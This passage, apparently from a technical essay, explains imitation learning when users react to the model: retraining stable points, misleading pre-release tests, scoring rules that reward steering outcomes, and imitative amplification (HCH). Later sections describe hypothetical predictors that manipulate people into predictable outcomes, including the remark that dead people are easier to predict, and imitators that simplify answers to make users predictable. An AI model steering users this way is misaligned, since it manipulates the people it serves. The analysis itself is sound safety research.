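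Except where noted, the table assumes that the imitator's list contains the writer's true policy. This assumption is especially doubtful for unrecorded suggestions. The suggestions depend on the imitator's calculations, so a model of the writer would have to include a model of the imitator. But the imitator runs every policy on its list, and a list of fast programs is unlikely to include one that runs the whole list.

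Fairness also explains why these theorems can refer to unassisted people when ordinary bounds cannot. If people respond only to past actions and the imitator acts exactly as they would, its presence makes no difference. Then r(u) = u and b = 0, so the bound on the distance from unassisted people falls to δ/(1 − κ). The running example is not fair in this sense, because an exact copy of unassisted people raises the share who choose A by ten points. Cohen and colleagues argue that it is unclear what imitation achieves if the environment responds differently to identical actions depending on who took them. People may well respond differently when they know they are working with a machine.

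The theorem about rare events is numerically weak even for fair demonstrators. With two actions, w = 0.5, α = 0.01 and 100 steps, its bound is below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10⁻⁴⁶⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on α and w is a weakness and do not know whether it can be improved.

An intermediate step in their proof gives a more useful bound. While the true policy is in the leading set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action itself than the demonstrator would be. When we include the times it asks for help, the probability of each action is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's, where θ is the probability of asking, so an action the demonstrator would never take still has probability zero. If θ stays at or below 1% for 100 steps, no sequence of events becomes more than 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as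 likely as under the demonstrator.

### Generalizing from people who have reacted

Developers often collect data from a limited group of users and then release the imitator to everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model trained on such a sample works for the whole population when the sample, the population or both react to the model.

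One theorem covers the case where the sample reacts to the model but the population does not. For an imitator, this means training on people the model has influenced and testing on unassisted people. The bound on the excess loss includes the usual terms for limited data, which shrink as the sample size n grows, and a term that increases with m/n, where m is the largest number of records that change in any round. More data removes this last term only if the share of people who react also shrinks. The term can also grow with repeated retraining, exponentially if the data and the model react strongly enough to each other.

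Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with 60,147 Germans who lost their jobs in 2012. A job centre might use a model to predict who will stay unemployed and offer those people training, which would change the outcomes. Within 14 days, 1,816 people, or 3%, had at least one change in their records. The theory then implies, with 95% probability, that the model's log loss is at most 0.3 nats higher on the original population than on the changed sample. About 0.01 of this comes from limited data and 0.29 from the changes. A model that always predicts 50% has a log loss of 0.693, so even a 3% change makes the guarantee quite loose. The data did not include the predictions that job centres used, so the example shows the size of the bound and not the effect of a real deployment.

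If the population also reacts, the error is worst when the sample fulfils the model's predictions and the population defies them. Suppose the developers of an email program retrain it on enthusiastic volunteers, who behave like the people in the running example. The imitator settles at 75% and matches the volunteers perfectly. The developers then release it to the overreacting people described earlier, who choose A with probability 1.25 − 1.5q. At q = 0.75, they choose A only 12.5% of the time, so the imitator is off by 62.5 percentage points.

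Rodemann and colleagues conclude that the model trained before any reaction has the tightest guarantee, and that developers should use the later data to estimate how many people will react. This is sensible if nothing is known about how the sample and the population differ. But the model with the tightest guarantee is not necessarily the most accurate. If everyone behaves as in the running example, the first imitator has an excess log loss of 0.020 nats for its users, and retraining reduces this to zero. The sample and the population more plausibly react alike when the sample is random, since volunteers or people from a single region may be quite different from everyone else.

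### Testing a new version before its release

Before developers replace an imitator, they usually test the new version on recent data. These data come from people who were using the old version. If the old imitator is π and the new one is π′, the test measures d(π′, r(π)), but after the release the imitation error will be d(π′, r(π′)). The two are related by

d(π′, r(π′)) ≤ d(π′, r(π)) + κ · d(π′, π).

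The error after release is therefore at most the test error plus the sensitivity times the size of the update. In the running example, the first retrained version has no error on existing data, but it is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points off once people adjust to it. If retraining is exact and κ is below 1, each new version is still better than the last.

However, the test can favour the wrong version if people react strongly. Suppose the users are again the people who overreact, and the current imitator suggests A 60% of the time. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

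| Version suggests A | Error on existing data | Error after people adjust |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (current) | 25 | 25 |
| 47.5% | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 35% | 0 | 37.5 |

The version with a perfect score is worse than the one it would replace, and a version with a mediocre score is the best of the three.

In *When Better Gets Worse*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study this problem for agents that repeatedly propose improvements to themselves. They distinguish a candidate's value in the world under the current policy from its value in the world the candidate would bring about. In a simplified poker game, updates that had looked like improvements made the agent worse in 2.5% of cases when the opponents had one step to adapt and in 51.7% when they had eight. In 51 of 90 test cases across three simulated environments, none of the candidates that scored best before deployment was among the best afterward.

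A test that is accurate on average can still fail on the updates developers propose. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a test scores a long list of policies correctly but swaps the scores of two neighbours. With 100 policies whose values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the average error is only 0.0002. But if the developers' method always proposes replacing the better of these two with the worse, every update that passes the test does harm. The choice is safe if the best candidate's true advantage is more than twice the largest error in any candidate's estimated improvement.

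Trial deployments measure the right quantity, but they are expensive. Wang and colleagues propose running a limited number of trials on the candidates whose results are most likely to change the decision. In a driving simulation with eight candidates, the average loss from choosing the wrong one was 0.0055 with this method, compared with 0.0435 when the trials were spread evenly. The method also helped considerably in one poker game but only slightly in another, and the main result in the third environment was inconclusive. These tests all used simulated agents and rewards, so they show that rankings can reverse but not how often this would happen with imitators of people.

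A trial with real users also has to last long enough for them to adjust. If only a fifth of people adjust in the first round, the 35% version in the last table would appear to be 7.5 points off and the 47.5% version 8.75 points off, so the developers would still choose the wrong one.

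## Which stable point is reached, and is it a good one?

In the running example, retraining leads to the same stable point wherever it starts. When people react more strongly, there can be several stable points, and an imitator at any of them matches its users perfectly.

### Several stable points

Suppose people ask the imitator for two suggestions, follow them if they agree, and otherwise ask for two more. If the imitator suggests A with probability q, these people choose A with probability

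r(q) = q² / (q² + (1 − q)²).

The stable points are 0, 1/2 and 1. Each retraining squares the odds q/(1 − q), so any imbalance grows.

| Times retrained | Starting at 55% | Starting at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The two processes end with opposite imitators, and both have an imitation error of zero. So does an imitator at 50%, although no real process would stay there. With 1,000 records, the first dataset would typically be off by 1.6 points, and after about seven rounds the imitator would be suggesting the same action almost every time. Accuracy cannot tell developers which of the three imitators to want. The starting point decides which one they get, and chance may decide the starting point. (An imitator that always gives its likeliest answer can have two stable points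 even when people react mildly, as an earlier section showed.)

The sensitivity here is 2, so the convergence theorem does not apply. Developers can remove the extra stable points by keeping enough records of unassisted people in the training mix. If unassisted people choose A half the time and their records make up 20% of the mix, the outer stable points move in to 11% and 89%. When their records make up half the mix, the only stable point left is 50%.

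Stable points can also differ greatly in their consequences. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely, and the forecast is self-consistent at 10%, 60% and 90%. Near 60%, changing the forecast by one percentage point changes the true probability by more than one point, so retraining moves the forecast away from 60%. A newspaper that starts at 55% ends up at 10%, and one that starts at 65% ends up at 90%. Both final forecasts are accurate, but a bank run is nine times as likely under the second.

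In *Which Echo Chamber?* (2021), Dong and Ratliff study which starting points lead to which outcome. They simulate a company that learns from its past hiring. Members of one group apply less often if they make up less than 30% of the people hired, and more often, up to a limit, if they make up more. Group membership does not affect productivity. The company's classifier learns this from either of two starting points, and after 300 rounds it nearly ignores group membership. But in the run that began with a classifier unfavourable to the group, its members had almost stopped applying, which would be hard to detect by comparing only the final classifiers.

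### Why lower loss is a poor guide

Performative risk is a model's loss on the data it brings about. It seems to offer a way to choose between stable points, or to find a model better than any of them. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) argue for minimizing it directly. They show that a stable point can have the highest performative risk of any model, even when it is the only stable point and the loss is strongly convex.

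In the simplest version of their example, a model θ causes every data point to equal 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and converges to 0, where the loss is 0. Every other model has a performative risk of −θ²/4, which is lower. This is a serious objection to retraining if the loss measures something the developers care about, such as money. But we can rewrite the loss as

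(θ − z)²/2 − z²/2.

The first term is the model's error, and the second depends only on the data. The model at 0 predicts its data exactly. The other models predict less accurately and have a lower loss only because they shift the data further from zero.

The same thing happens with log loss in the running example. The table splits each imitator's loss into entropy (how unpredictable its users are) and imitation error.

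| Imitator | Suggests A | People choose A | Entropy (nats) | Imitation error (nats) | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 50% | 60% | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.693 |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 0.562 | 0 | 0.562 |
| Performative optimum | 95% | 87% | 0.386 | 0.048 | 0.434 |

The optimum is a worse imitator than the stable point, because it suggests A eight percentage points too often. Its loss is lower because its users have become more predictable. It has also moved them further from their unassisted rate of 50%.

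Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, analyse this trade-off for squared error. They code the two outcomes as −1/2 and 1/2. If the prediction is θ and the true average is p, the expected loss is

(θ − p)² + (1/4 − p²).

The first term is the prediction error. The second is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor, and it shrinks as p approaches either extreme. They assume that a prediction θ moves the average to p = αθ + (1 − |α|)s, where s is the average without any influence and α is the strength of the influence. α is positive when people follow predictions. If α is between 0 and 1/2, the best prediction is (1 − α)s/(1 − 2α), or the nearest extreme if that value lies beyond it.

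Suppose people would choose A 70% of the time without any influence, and α is 0.3. A naive model, which predicts the average of the data it last saw, predicts 70%. People then choose A 70% of the time, so the prediction is exact and has not changed their choices. The model with the lowest performative risk predicts 85%, and people then choose A 74.5% of the time. Its loss is 0.201, compared with 0.210 for the naive model. When α is 1/2 or more, the best prediction is always 0% or 100%. In the running example, which has the same form, α is 0.6, so under squared error the optimal imitator always suggests A, although its users choose A only 90% of the time.

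The comparison comes out differently when people react against predictions. With α = −0.3, a naive prediction of 70% leads people to choose A 58% of the time. The performative optimum predicts 58.8%, and people choose A 61.4% of the time, so the optimum is more accurate and shifts their choices less. But this holds for a naive model that is deployed only once. If its developers kept retraining it, its prediction would settle at 60.8%, exactly the rate at which people would then choose A.

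Aiming for low imitation error instead of low loss removes the incentive to make people predictable. But the imitation error is zero at every stable point, so it can't be used to choose between them.

### Ignoring influence and exploiting it

Log loss no longer rewards honesty once predictions affect outcomes, as Oesterheld and colleagues show. Consider a stable prediction q for two actions. If a forecaster raises it slightly, the expected log score changes at a rate of

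(slope of the response) × log(q / (1 − q)).

Changing the prediction alone would have no first-order effect on the loss at this point, because a proper score is flat at the true probability, so the whole change comes from the shift in what people do. That change is zero only if people do not react or if q is 1/2. At the stable point of the running example, the loss changes at a rate of 0.6 × log 3, or about 0.66, so suggesting A one percentage point more often lowers it by almost 0.007 nats.

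Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has this problem for some responses, including some with a sensitivity below 1 and a single stable point. If the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a best-scoring prediction that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is almost never stable. In 948 simulated problems with five outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring prediction and the true probabilities was 0.10. The simulated responses were random and linear, so this figure is weak evidence about real people.

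Under log loss, the best-scoring forecast in the bank example is about 97%, which makes the probability of a run about 94%. The forecaster could have published an honest forecast of 10%, but it would have scored worse because a run is harder to predict when its probability is 10% than when it is 94%.

When there are only two outcomes and the sensitivity has a known limit, changing the scoring rule can bring the best prediction as close to a stable one as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues call such rules impractical because they must penalize a mistake of a given size exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. If there are several stable points, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the distance between the best prediction and a stable one arbitrarily small, and most imitators choose among far more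 than two actions.

Ordinary retraining avoids this incentive because it does not reward a candidate for the behaviour it would cause. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this could make a predictor safer, since the starting conditions, rather than optimization, determine which stable point is reached. An imitator trained this way can still influence its users, moving them to 75% or to 100%.

Developers can introduce the reward by accident if they give several versions to separate groups of users and keep the version with the lowest log loss on its own group. In the running example, the version that suggests A 95% of the time would have a lower loss than the stable one (0.434 against 0.562). To avoid this, they could retrain a model on each group's data and see how much it improves on the version that group used. Retraining would not improve on the stable version, but it would improve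 on the other by 0.048 nats. Training on total loss over several deployments creates a similar incentive. Tsoy and colleagues find that even when each model is tested before people adapt to it, a model's best first prediction is biased if a second will follow, because the first prediction can make the second easier.

A very capable predictor might exploit its influence even without such a reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a model trained only on historical text, which its predictions never affected. Training therefore neither rewarded nor penalized it for taking its own influence into account, and its behaviour once its predictions affect what happens depends on how it generalizes. If it searches for predictions that will come true, it may favour outcomes that are easy to forecast, and the paper points out that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. If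 people refuse to act on predictions that look bad, the search would favour predictable futures that merely look good to them. The paper presents this as a possibility, and nobody has shown that trained models reason this way.

As a remedy, the paper proposes having the model predict what would happen in a world where nobody sees its predictions. For an imitator, this means predicting what the demonstrator would do unassisted. The paper warns that a world in which people ignore powerful predictors is unlikely, so the model might predict as if something strange had happened there.

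### Demonstrators who consult the imitator

Some researchers want the imitator to change the demonstrator. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Paul Christiano imagines a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this process HCH and considers it the best precise definition he knows of a person's "enlightened judgment". On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes describes the underlying idea as what a person would answer if they thought more and had more resources.

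*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) explains how developers might approximate HCH by *imitative amplification*. Let Amp(M) be the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to an imitator M. The developers train M to imitate Amp(M), give the new imitator to the person, and repeat. This is repeated retraining with Amp as the response map. With unlimited data and a perfect learner, the intended result is a stable point, where M = Amp(M).

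For example, suppose a person can reliably add two numbers but not more. The first imitator learns from the unassisted person, so it can add two numbers. With its help, the person can add four by splitting the list in half, asking the imitator for the total of each half and adding the results. The next imitator learns to add four numbers directly, and a person who consults it can add eight. After ten rounds of retraining, the imitator can add 2,048. Each imitator learned only from a person doing one small step with whatever help was available.

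The sensitivity of this process can be as high as 2, since the person relies on two answers and either could be wrong. Retraining converges anyway, because each question depends only on smaller ones. The person adds two numbers without consulting the imitator, so those answers are right after one round whatever the first imitator was like. Answers for lists of four depend only on answers for lists of two, so they are right after two rounds, and so on.

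This argument fails if questions do not get smaller. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, any answer satisfies M = Amp(M), as when the training data contain only copies. A commenter on Christiano's post raises a worse possibility, a "universal answer" that persuades whoever reads it to repeat it. Christiano agrees that HCH has many solutions in such cases and says he would not count on a training method to find a good one.

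A depth limit makes the definition unique. Level 0 is Hugh alone, and at each higher level Hugh can consult only the level below. The same commenter asks what ten levels could achieve if each person had a day to think and could ask ten questions. That tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or 3 million years. Christiano guesses that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but says most people are less optimistic. The commenter doubts it, because a person can't become fluent in calculus in one day.

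Depth also gives errors more chances to enter. Adding 2,048 numbers in pairs takes 2,047 additions. If people slip in one addition in 1,000, the chance that all of them are right is only 13%. Checking helps a great deal. Suppose a person makes an error of their own with probability e, consults the imitator on b subquestions, and fails to notice a fraction m of the wrong answers. If each round of training adds an error of at most δ, the error rate xₙ at level n satisfies

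xₙ ≤ e + δ + b·m·xₙ₋₁,

and when b·m is below 1 it never exceeds (e + δ)/(1 − b·m), provided that it starts below this level. With e = 0.1%, perfect training, two subquestions and one wrong answer in five unnoticed, the limit is 0.17% at any depth. With ten subquestions, people would have to catch more than nine wrong answers in ten. That may be hard, because everyone in the tree is a copy of the same person and probably has the same blind spots.

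Imitative amplification is meant to have a limit that consists entirely of people. Hubinger argues that developers can control what those people do, so all of the optimization should come from human thought. Whether the result is good still depends on who the people are and what policy they follow, and he acknowledges that they might follow a harmful one by accident or on purpose. Some problems may also require flashes of insight that nobody can break into subquestions. Christiano sees a tension between safety and ability, because a person who is more guarded about the answers they receive is more likely to keep the system faithful to their interests but gets less out of it.

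Training can also go wrong even if HCH itself is good. Hubinger notes that an imitator that cares about the consequences of its answers might simplify them, because a person who reads simpler answers is easier to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* is pessimistic about amplification because the training data come from a procedure that includes an AI, so the model may learn to predict what an AI would write instead of what a person would. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers modest amplification intuitively safe but expects it to preserve safety only up to a point. It suggests increasing amplification in small steps and checking at each one.

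### Learning or steering

Behind the worry about self-fulfilling predictions is the view that the unassisted demonstrator is the standard and every change is contamination. Amplification is based on the opposite view, that people who have consulted a good imitator know more, and that a model of them as they were before would preserve their mistakes. Each view is sometimes right. In the running example, people might switch from B to A because B is a common error that they recognise once they see A suggested, or just because A is quicker to accept. The records and the stable point of 75% would be the same in both cases.

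In medicine, a model's accuracy can conceal harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that uses predicted survival to decide which patients with advanced cancer receive radiotherapy. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But these patients would have benefited from it, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. They now die sooner, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

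With some invented numbers, this example has two stable points. Suppose 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it, and the hospital treats anyone whose predicted chance of survival is above 30%. If the model predicts 40%, the hospital treats these patients and 40% survive, but if it predicts 20%, the hospital withholds treatment and 20% survive. Either prediction matches the outcomes it leads to, so retraining doesn't change it. If the hospital stops treating these patients, its new records will contain no evidence that treatment works. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* likewise argues that such predictions inhibit learning.

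A change in accuracy after deployment doesn't show whether a stable point is good either. van Amsterdam and colleagues show that better discrimination can mean that a model helped patients or harmed them, depending on whether the outcome is desirable and whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one. They also prove, in their setting, that a model whose predicted probabilities are right both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it has not changed any outcomes. Similarly, an imitator that matches both unassisted people and its own users may save its users time, but it has not changed how often they choose each action. Developers who want an assistant to improve people's decisions therefore have to accept some difference between its behavior and that of unassisted people.

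We need evidence from outside the loop to tell whether a change is an improvement. If the task has a right answer, we can compare how well influenced and unassisted people do on it. If it doesn't, we can test whether the influence depends on what the imitator recommends. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, assistants with opposite opinions shifted people's posts by about the same amount in opposite directions. At most one of the assistants could have moved people towards a better-founded view, so the size of the shift isn't evidence of its merit. If people accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones, that would be some evidence of learning, but someone would first have to judge which suggestions were good without relying on people the imitator had already influenced.
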